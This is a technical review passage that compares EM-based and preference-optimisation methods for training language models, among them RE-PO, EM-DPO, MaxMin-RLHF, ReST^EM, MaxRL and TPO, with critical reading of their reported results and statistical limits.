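Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts, combining RE-PO with the DPO, SimPO, IPO and CPO losses. They added no noise to the data. Because it has no record of who labelled what, they treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

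| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

The gains range from 1.3 to 7.0 points and average 3.4. Without the length correction, they range from 1.4 to 7.0. The win rates have no error bars, but each is based on 805 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. Several of the gains could individually be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight are positive.

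A simpler remedy, *label smoothing*, gives every label the same small probability of being wrong. It beat RE-PO with CPO on Mistral (28.5%) and with SimPO on Llama (48.1%), but scored lower in the other six cases. Two losses designed for noisy labels, rDPO and Hölder-DPO, also scored below RE-PO with DPO on both models.

Only the DPO rows isolate the effect of the label weights. To obtain $p$ from another loss, RE-PO compares the loss for the recorded order with the loss for the reverse order:

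$$p = \sigma\big(\mathcal{L}(y_l \succ y_w) - \mathcal{L}(y_w \succ y_l)\big)$$

For DPO, the conversion gives the usual Bradley-Terry probability. IPO minimises the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios, $h$, and a fixed target, so that training stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The conversion cancels the squares and removes the target, leaving $p = \sigma(2h/\beta)$, which is DPO's probability on a different scale. In CPO, a term that trains the policy to imitate preferred responses becomes another contrast between the two responses. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion can change such losses. Their largest gain in uncorrected win rate, 7.0 points for IPO on Llama, therefore comes from a comparison in which both the loss and the treatment of labels differ.

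The 7-point gain for DPO on Mistral depends on using a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1. Changing either one reduced the length-controlled win rate to between 30.1% and 33.4%, a gain of 1.6 to 4.9 points over DPO. At the two slowest update rates, the win rate without length control fell slightly below DPO's 28.6%. The chosen settings were the best of those tested on the same benchmark used to measure the 7-point gain, so that figure is probably an overestimate.

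MultiPref provides a more realistic test because it contains labels from 227 identified people. Training on it with RE-PO instead of plain DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. With a different AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points. These results are good evidence that RE-PO helps with real human labels, but they do not show that knowing who gave each label matters, because the comparison does not include a RE-PO run with a single reliability shared by all annotators.

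Cao and colleagues injected noise only in a separate test of the reliability estimates, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth. In one version, they made a single annotator's labels steadily noisier. In another, they degraded only one of two annotators' labels. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely in both. But the errors were artificial. An annotator who always favours confident answers makes systematic errors, which the policy could learn as if they were correct. The test also did not measure response quality, so it does not show how much RE-PO's advantage grows with the amount of noise.

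The extra computation is modest, at about 11% more training time on average, although SimPO took 32% to 40% longer.

### When the policy trusts its own mistakes

RE-PO uses the policy to estimate whether the labels that train it are correct. Suppose the policy confidently prefers a wrong answer and a careful annotator marks the right one. With $p = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the update towards the right answer is less than a tenth as strong as DPO's. The low $w$ also reduces the annotator's estimated reliability, which weakens the effect of that person's other labels. RE-PO could therefore underestimate the reliability of an annotator who repeatedly corrects the same fault in the model.

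Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates of annotator reliability converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a policy whose preference probabilities are already correct and not all 0.5. It therefore shows that RE-PO can identify unreliable annotators when it already has a good policy, but not that it can learn the policy and the reliabilities at the same time.

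Learning both at once has a basic ambiguity. The probability of a recorded label is

$$p\,\rho + (1-p)(1-\rho)$$

which stays the same if $p$ becomes $1-p$ and $\rho$ becomes $1-\rho$. A policy with every preference reversed, combined with annotators who are usually wrong, fits the data exactly as well as the sensible solution. More labels of the same kind cannot settle which is true. One has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong, or have some labels known to be correct.

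RE-PO makes this assumption through its starting values. Cao and colleagues start $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1, and also cite the good preferences of the chat models they begin with. With DPO, though, only the starting $\rho$ matters, because DPO measures preference relative to the reference policy. The two policies are identical at the start, so $p$ is exactly 0.5 for every pair however good the model is. Then $w = \rho$, and the first update follows the labels if $\rho$ is above 0.5 and opposes them if it is below. If $\rho$ is exactly 0.5, neither the policy nor $\rho$ changes, just as EM got stuck when both coins started with the same bias.

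Label errors can also be hard to distinguish from real disagreement. If 70% of labels on a pair favour one response, all annotators may prefer it, with 30% of the labels being mistakes ($p = 1$, $\rho = 0.7$). Or the labels may all be correct, with annotators' preferences split 70–30 ($p = 0.7$, $\rho = 1$). A model that shares information across many pairs can partly separate the two explanations, but only if its assumptions about how preferences vary between pairs are right.

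### MaxMin-RLHF: one reward model per group

RE-PO treats disagreement as error. Methods that look for hidden groups of annotators treat it as a difference in what people want. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use EM to sort annotators into a chosen number of groups:

1. The E-step assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable. The assignment is all or nothing.
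2. The M-step retrains each group's reward model on its members' comparisons.
3. After the groups settle, PPO trains a single policy. At each round it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The last step compares reward scores between groups. The zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary, yet adding 5 to all of one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off. The published algorithm does not put the scores on a common scale.

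Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2, with simulated annotators, of whom 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF trained the model to write positive reviews but not to keep them short, while MaxMin-RLHF trained it to do both.

The next experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance. With 60 simulated annotators split evenly, EM assigned all of them to the correct group by the fourth round.

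The table compares the resulting policies with the original Tulu model, using GPT-4 as the judge. For each of three pairs of simulated groups, it gives the win rate for the worse-served group.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

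MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its reward models from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer baseline. The lead over that baseline is smaller, between 0.8 and 5.5 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

*MPO* (2025), a later paper unrelated to maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (also abbreviated MPO), adds two practical objections. Training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

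### EM-DPO: one policy per group

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, remove the reward models. Their method, EM-DPO, trains a policy for each group and lets annotators belong partly to several. If $a_k$ is the estimated share of annotators in group $k$, and $P_k$ is the probability that group $k$'s policy gives to a choice, the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to the group is

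$$g_{ik} = \frac{a_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_\ell a_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

Suppose two groups of annotators are equal in size. Policy A assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to an annotator's three choices, and policy B assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.100, so the annotator belongs to group A with probability 0.77. The M-step then weights this annotator's comparisons by 0.77 in the DPO loss for policy A and by 0.23 in the loss for policy B.

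Partial membership matters mainly when each person labels only a few examples. If each of a person's choices is on average 1.3 times as likely under group A as under group B, 32 choices make group A about 4,400 times as probable as group B, which is practically the same as assigning the person entirely to group A.

The result again depends on the starting point. The published algorithm lists identical copies of one model and equal group shares as its starting point, but with these, every annotator would belong equally to every group at every iteration. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by first sorting the annotators with a standard clustering method, though they warn that EM remains sensitive to the starting groups.

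If a developer knows which group a user belongs to, the developer can give that user the group's policy. Otherwise, a further step trains one shared policy to minimise the largest *regret* of any group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one. The algorithm alternates between training on all the comparisons with weighted DPO and giving more weight to groups with high regret. The arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards doesn't affect its regret, because any added constant cancels in the subtraction. However, groups that choose more consistently still have more widely spaced scores, so their regrets tend to be larger.

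In one test, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 annotators from British, Indonesian, Mexican and Pakistani survey results, each answering 32 questions. For each country, they picked the best policy in the collection and measured how often it ranked two answers as that country's annotators did. Averaged over the four countries, EM-DPO reached 73.5%, a single DPO policy 73.0%, and policies trained using the annotators' true countries 74.0%. Knowing the true countries added only one percentage point over a single policy, so EM had little to gain on this task.

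EM-DPO looked much better when measured by the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. It beat even the policies trained with the true country labels, and did so for all four countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found further structure within countries. But a policy can widen its score gaps without ranking more answers correctly, so a wider gap is weak evidence that the policy serves a group well.

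The shared policy cut the largest regret from 3.18 under single-policy DPO to 1.73, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in another test, which used simulated personalities. The regrets come from the learned group policies, so they can't be more reliable than the grouping.

A later survey, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), describes EM-style training of separate policies for hidden types as a prominent line of research. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that EM adds a lot of complexity without guarantees, and that identifying the types takes extra assumptions. It shows that even knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person helps a developer train one policy for the average of people's rewards.

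### When data can separate noise from disagreement

RE-PO and EM-DPO can treat the same labels in opposite ways. Suppose most annotators like detailed answers and a minority consistently prefers short ones. EM-DPO could give the minority its own policy. RE-PO would lower the minority's reliability, and if it fell to 0.2, a label from this group on a pair with $p = 0.5$ would push the policy away from the short answer the person chose and towards the detailed one. If some annotators instead misread the instructions, EM-DPO may treat their errors as a preference and train a policy to match.

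Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what kinds of feedback would distinguish these cases. If anonymous labels on a pair split evenly, their analysis allows three extreme explanations and many mixtures of them.

| Explanation for an even split | Same person gives the same answer twice | People who decline to choose, if allowed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
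| Everyone answers at random | 50% | None | Average out the noise |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 100% | None | Personalise |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | Everyone | Ask for more information or abstain |

Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases, no matter how many a developer collects. Asking the same people twice reveals lasting disagreement, and letting them decline to choose reveals missing preferences, so a developer needs both to tell the three cases apart. The share of lasting disagreement is twice the amount by which the rate of disagreement between two different people exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer.

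A person's repeated answers must be independent of one another, apart from the influence of their stable view. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make random error look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data made to match its assumptions. With up to 64 repeated pairs of answers per question, the combined feedback reliably identified the right response, but the formal guarantee for the same thresholds would need about 9,000 pairs for a single question at 95% confidence. Few preference datasets contain nearly that many repeated answers about any pair of responses.

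Three-way choices are another approach. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which each person makes only one choice, and half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

Choices among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the annotators score a formal, a neutral and a casual letter at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse the scores. Together they choose the formal and casual letters 44% of the time each and the neutral one 12% of the time, whereas an indifferent population would choose each a third of the time. The proof that three-way choices reveal the full mix of preferences assumes unlimited annotators, sufficiently varied responses, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Even under these conditions,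 a developer would learn only the mix, not which group a particular person belongs to.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this case with simulated annotators, including two groups with opposite personalities. The table shows how often the best policy for each group ranked its choices correctly.

| Method | First opposed group | Second opposed group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
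| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the true groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the opposed groups but closed only about a quarter of the gap between a single policy and known groups. Each three-way choice carries more information than a two-way one, so part of the improvement may come from more data.

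Labels can reveal more when they are linked to individuals, even if every choice is between two responses. In the letter example, each person follows their taste 88% of the time on a formal-versus-neutral pair. Two independent answers from one person would match 79% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from two random people. These links can be used to check RE-PO's results on MultiPref, where some of the 227 annotators got low reliabilities at every starting value. If those annotators were careless, they should agree with one another only about as often as chance. If they agree much more often, they share either a real preference or a misunderstanding of the task, and researchers could find out which by reading their choices or asking them.

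## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

In these experiments, a checker, not a person, scores the responses. The policy answers a mathematics problem or writes a program, and the checker compares the answer with the known one or runs the program on test cases. A response that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Researchers call this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

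These results are relevant to human feedback because the EM update is the same wherever the scores come from. When a reward model supplies the scores, a bad result may come from the update or from errors in the scores, and it is hard to tell which. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes checkable rewards as reliable and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them, so a failure on these tasks is more likely to come from the update. However, the checker checks only the final answer. When Singh and colleagues gave a model the correct answer while it wrote its solution, it produced many more solutions that reached that answer by wrong reasoning.

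These tasks leave out much of what makes human preferences difficult to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) points out that rule-based checkers work well in mathematics but cannot give credit for partly correct answers. Other tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key. Tasks with checkable answers also have no reward model to exploit. In the Gemma experiment, the version of PMPO that learned fastest was also the first to over-optimise its reward model. An experiment with a reliable checker would have shown the faster learning but not this drawback.

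### ReST^EM on PaLM 2

ReST^EM, from 2023, was an early large-scale test of EM with a checker. In each round, it fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the latest correct solutions. Singh and colleagues applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set and 2,342 programming problems from the introductory part of APPS. The model generated 32 solutions to each MATH problem and 64 to each APPS problem.

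ReST^EM keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without this limit, a MATH problem that the model always solves would have 32 times as much influence as one it solves once in 32 samples. The EM derivation avoids this imbalance by dividing by the normaliser $Z(x)$, which here is the model's success rate on the problem. ReST^EM omits the normaliser, and the limit partly makes up for that by cutting the ratio from 32 to 10.

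Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for PaLM 2-S and by 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for a small model specialised in code and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more, but these differences are small compared with the likely noise. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000, and repeating the runs to measure the variation would have taken too many resources.

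Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, accuracy fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets, so the model was probably overfitting to a small set of problems. The EM guarantee covers only the problems used in training, so these results do not contradict it. Extra rounds helped somewhat on MATH, since a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%.

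The original ReST continues training from the previous round's model. Restarting from the pretrained model instead made little difference on APPS, but it gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training. Restarting limits how far the policy can drift over several rounds, which is the usual purpose of a KL penalty.

Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution per problem for about 5,000 MATH problems. The model learned more from its own solutions, perhaps because they were closer to what it would normally write. However, PaLM 2-S learned more from the solutions of PaLM 2-L, a stronger model, than from its own, so the strength of the source can matter more than this similarity.

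The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L also kept a useful amount of variety in its answers. Singh and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It improved at every $k$ they tested, though typically most at $k = 1$. Taking the most common of 64 answers gave 48.8% accuracy on MATH, compared with 44.0% for the original model.

The main baseline was fine-tuning on human-written solutions, so the study does not show how ReST^EM compares with policy gradient methods. Developers have largely moved to methods that keep sampling from the current policy, such as GRPO. Filtering for correct answers is still used to prepare fine-tuning data, as in DeepSeek's R1.

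### Rejection sampling compared with GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with policy-gradient methods in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, and tuned the settings of every method. For RAFT and GRPO, they sampled four responses per problem. Their version of RAFT keeps every correct response instead of only one per problem, and fine-tunes the current policy in small, frequent batches.

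The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. Reinforce is plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and it uses the same ratio and clipping.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
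| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT, the closest of these to a textbook M-step, trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. RAFT++ closed most of that gap without training on any wrong answers. It needed clipping to do so, because a version with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Since RAFT++ has only positive weights, clipping stops a batch from raising any token's probability too far. V-MPO needed a similar limit on its M-step to train large networks reliably.

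RAFT learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the entropy of its policy dropped quickly and GRPO overtook it. An exact EM step with right-or-wrong rewards would preserve the relative probabilities of all correct responses. With only four samples, though, a correct approach that is missing from the batch by chance loses probability relative to those in it. Over hundreds of iterations, these omissions can make the policy's responses much less varied, so it finds fewer new solutions.

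Training on wrong answers seems to have helped little in these experiments. Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO's lead over Reinforce came mainly from giving no weight to problems on which every response was wrong. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation had little effect. A version of Reinforce that dropped problems with all-wrong or all-correct responses scored 56.4 with Qwen and 28.5 with Llama, level with GRPO.

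Rejected examples were much more useful in PMPO's robot-stacking experiment, where the policy had to learn from a fixed archive containing a lot of bad behaviour. Here the model could keep generating new answers, and the label "wrong" covered everything from hopeless attempts to sound methods with one arithmetic error.

### The weight on hard problems

EM also gives hard problems more weight than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Let $p$ be the policy's pass rate, the probability that it answers a given problem correctly. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of $p$, while EM maximises the average of $\log p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1/p$, which grows as the pass rate falls.

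*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO lies between the two. With right-or-wrong rewards, rejection sampling approximately maximises $\log p$, and GRPO approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The table gives the resulting weight on the gradient of $p$, omitting a constant factor for GRPO.

| Pass rate $p$ | Standard reinforcement learning | GRPO, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | EM, $1/p$ |
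|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training method called MaxRL. Suppose the policy generates $N$ responses to a problem and $K$ of them are correct. Ordinary policy gradient adds up the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta$ for the correct responses and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by $K$ instead, which gives the average over the correct responses.

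A finite sample cannot deliver the full weight of $1/p$, because a problem with no correct samples contributes nothing. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average over successes maximises only the first $N$ terms of a series for $\log p$. The weight on a problem is then

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p}$$

At a pass rate of 1%, this is 7.7 with eight samples and 63 with a hundred. Extra samples therefore change what MaxRL maximises, while in ordinary policy gradient they only make the same update less noisy.

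MaxRL also subtracts the average gradient over all $N$ responses, which usually reduces noise. A correct response then has weight $1/K - 1/N$ and a wrong one has weight $-1/N$. With one correct response out of four, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25.

Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in every setting they tested and was up to 20 times as sample-efficient at test time, given a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates MaxRL's objective and weighting as part of its own derivation.

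Giving rare successes a large weight could be harmful with human feedback. Suppose a reward model wrongly accepts 1% of bad responses, and the policy has no good response to a certain prompt. The policy then appears to pass 1% of the time on that prompt, entirely because of the reward model's errors, and the logarithm multiplies the weight on those errors by 100. A checker that rarely makes mistakes avoids most of this problem, so MaxRL's success in mathematics may not carry over to preferences.

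### EM policy gradient

Xu (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason via EM Policy Gradient*, proposes EM as a simpler alternative to GRPO. The E-step samples several responses per problem from the previous iteration's policy and scores them. The M-step then follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[(\tilde{R}(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

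where $\tilde{R}$ is a smoothed reward and $b$ is a baseline, often the batch average. PPO and GRPO would multiply each term by a ratio of new to old probabilities and clip it. EM policy gradient omits both, because the lower bound in the EM derivation averages over the old policy's responses.

To smooth the rewards, Xu subtracts their mean over a batch, divides by their standard deviation and applies the sigmoid function. This changes very little when the rewards are simply right or wrong. If a quarter of the responses in a batch are correct, the smoothed rewards are 0.85 for correct responses and 0.36 for wrong ones. Subtracting their average leaves 0.37 and −0.12, which are 0.49 times the values that plain rewards of 1 and 0 would give. The factor is the same for every response in the batch, so smoothing has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

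The method is therefore closer to ordinary policy gradient than its name suggests. The EM derivation allows only non-negative weights, and the revised paper's proof of steady improvement does not cover the baseline. On old data, the baseline pushes the policy away from its previous responses, and no clipping or anchor limits this effect. Xu reduces the risk by using samples from only one iteration earlier. If each batch is used for only one update, the probability ratio equals 1, so omitting it makes no difference.

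Xu tested the method on Qwen2.5 models, using GSM8K and about 8,000 MATH problems from the harder levels.

| Starting model | GSM8K, EM | GSM8K, GRPO | Harder MATH, EM | Harder MATH, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.4% | 73.9% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 7B | 88.8% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Math-7B | 91.8% | 0.4% | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| 14B Instruct | 95.2% | 94.0% | 80.8% | 81.6% |

EM policy gradient scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but mostly by small margins. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score near 90% has a standard error of almost a point, not counting variation between training runs. The largest margins are on Math-7B, where GRPO failed to learn GSM8K at all. Xiong and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO successfully, which suggests a problem with Xu's GRPO runs on this model. The same problem may explain the 3.9-point lead on MATH.

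The reward curves for the 1.5B and Math-7B models rose and levelled off within about 200 steps, so training without ratios or clipping can work over a short run. This is weak evidence that removing ratios and clipping helps, since clipping improved RAFT in the better-tuned experiments by Xiong and colleagues. Methods other than EM can also learn from slightly old samples. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* adapts GRPO to older samples and finds that the adapted version does at least as well as the standard one.

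A KL penalty was unnecessary for the 1.5B model but helped the 14B one. Xu suggests that a weak model has to move far from its starting point, which a penalty would hinder, while a strong model has more existing ability that it could lose in training.

EM and GRPO differed most clearly in response length. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model's responses settled at 120–180 tokens with EM and typically ran to 200–500 with GRPO. On the harder MATH problems, Math-7B's responses averaged 400–600 tokens with EM and about 700–900 with GRPO. Shorter responses at similar accuracy take less compute to generate.

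This difference may come from how GRPO treats length. GRPO, as formulated in *SPS* (2026), divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 400 tokens is therefore penalised half as strongly per token as one of 200, so training does less to discourage long, failing attempts. Xu's gradient uses the log-probability of the whole response, without dividing by length. If this explains the result, GRPO without the division would also give shorter answers.

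### Target policy optimisation

Jean Kaddour's target policy optimisation (TPO), from April 2026, keeps the E-step's target distribution but fits the policy to it differently. The policy generates $K$ responses to a prompt. Let $p_i$ be response $i$'s share of the probability that the policy gives to the whole group. TPO standardises the scores within the group, as the original version of GRPO does, and uses the result $u_i$ to build the target:

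$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\mathrm{old}} \exp(u_i)}{\sum_k p_k^{\mathrm{old}} \exp(u_k)}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i^\theta$, whose gradient with respect to $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is $p_i^\theta - q_i$. Training therefore raises the probability of a response when its current share $p_i^\theta$ is below its target $q_i$, and lowers it when the share is above the target.

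Suppose four responses are equally likely and only one is correct. The correct response has a standardised score of 1.73, and the others each have a score of −0.58. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the responses' log-probabilities up or down.

| | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Share under the old policy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Target share | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary M-step with weights from $\exp(u_i)$ | +0.77 | +0.08 |
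| TPO, first update | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| TPO, once the shares match the target | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, until clipping applies | +1.73 | −0.58 |

An ordinary M-step would still train the model to imitate the wrong responses a little. TPO lowers their share of the probability without a separate negative term, because one response's share can grow only if the others' shares shrink. TPO's loss also has a lower bound, so it does not need PMPO's anchor weight to keep training from pushing wrong responses down without limit.

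TPO constrains only the relative probabilities within the group. If all four log-probabilities fell by the same amount, the loss would not change, and the lost probability could go to responses outside the group. DPO has the same weakness.

Long responses create another difficulty. In a group of 16 responses with one correct answer, the target raises the odds of the correct answer against each wrong one by a factor of about 62, but two responses of several hundred tokens can differ in probability by a factor of many billions. If the formula used those raw probabilities, the target would often be almost the same as the old distribution, and the policy would hardly learn. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens is one way to avoid this.

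### TPO with rare rewards

Kaddour's main tests used small transformers that learned to manipulate short sequences, for example by reversing them. In the hardest version, the reward came only at the end of the sequence. With two possible tokens and a length of ten, a random answer is completely right about once in 1,024 tries.

| Terminal reward, length 10 | TPO's error | GRPO's error |
|---|---|---|
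| Same number of prompts | 7.4% | 50.4% |
| Same number of sampled responses | 19.0% | 48.7% |

TPO's error more than doubled when the methods sampled the same number of responses, which is the fairer test. Some of its lead in the first row therefore seems to come from extra sampling, but the remaining gap is large. If the error is the share of wrong tokens, GRPO did no better than guessing.

TPO was also less sensitive to changes in settings. At length 8, its final error stayed below 2.3% whether training made one pass over each batch or 16. GRPO's error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with 16. TPO's gradient fell to almost zero once the policy had converged, while GRPO's kept changing the policy after its error had stopped falling. TPO's fixed target explains this, since repeated passes over a batch stop changing the policy once it reaches the target.

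The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Kaddour reports different errors across sets of runs at what appears to be the same setting (length 8, groups of 32, four passes): 12.7%, 6.3% and 4.4% for GRPO, and 0.05% and 2.6% for TPO.

One ablation seems to conflict with the finding of Xiong and colleagues about problems with only wrong answers. When Kaddour removed all groups with identical scores from GRPO's loss, its error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. This is probably because this version of GRPO had a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the one that generated the batch. Groups with identical scores affect GRPO's updates only through this penalty, so removing them weakened it. In the Reinforce runs by Xiong and colleagues, groups with only wrong answers lowered the probability of every response the model had tried.

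### TPO on language models

Kaddour then compared TPO with GRPO on two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Both methods sampled 16 responses per prompt.

On GSM8K, TPO brought Qwen3 to 50% accuracy about ten steps sooner than GRPO, but both methods finished at about 85–87%. The gap was much wider on graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours. TPO reached about 0.96 on both models, while GRPO reached 0.81 on the distilled model and stayed near zero for 300 steps on Qwen3. The pattern was similar on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The puzzle scores come from training, so they do not measure how well either model would handle new puzzles.

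The GRPO run may have failed partly because of its settings. Kaddour used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times what Xiong and colleagues used. On GSM8K, both methods had a KL penalty and trained only a small set of added weights, but Kaddour mentions neither safeguard in describing the puzzle runs. GRPO without a KL penalty had already collapsed in Kaddour's small-scale tests when rewards were rare. TPO's target includes an anchor, so the puzzle runs may have compared an anchored method with an unanchored one.

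### The target or the normalisation

TPO and GRPO both standardise scores within the group, so standardisation alone cannot explain the difference between them. In a more direct test, Kaddour used TPO's standardised scores as ordinary policy-gradient weights, and this version did worst in the ablation. Xiong and colleagues also found that standardising rewards mattered little on mathematics problems. Both results suggest the benefit came from fitting a target.

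But the target both sets where the probability should go and limits how far the policy moves, and the ablation apparently removed both functions. Kaddour reports that another policy-gradient method with no such limit had 2.0% error with one pass over each batch and 48.3% with four, so the missing limit could account for much of the damage. GRPO with a well-tuned KL penalty on the puzzles would be a better test.

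TPO also gives hard problems more weight than GRPO does. For a choice among ten actions with a 10% chance of success, Kaddour calculates a relative weight of 0.73 for TPO, 0.33 for GRPO and 1 for supervised learning on the correct action. MaxRL gets a similar shift just by dividing by the number of successes. Comparing TPO with MaxRL on the same groups of responses would show whether TPO's target adds anything beyond this change in weights.

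Standardising the scores can amplify a reward model's small errors, as in GRPO, so it matters more when people's preferences replace the checker. If one response scores 0.001 and the rest score 0, TPO builds the same target as if the scores were 1 and 0. Kaddour acknowledges this weakness but did not test TPO with a reward model. A fixed temperature, as in the original E-step, would keep the target close to the old policy when the scores differ this little.
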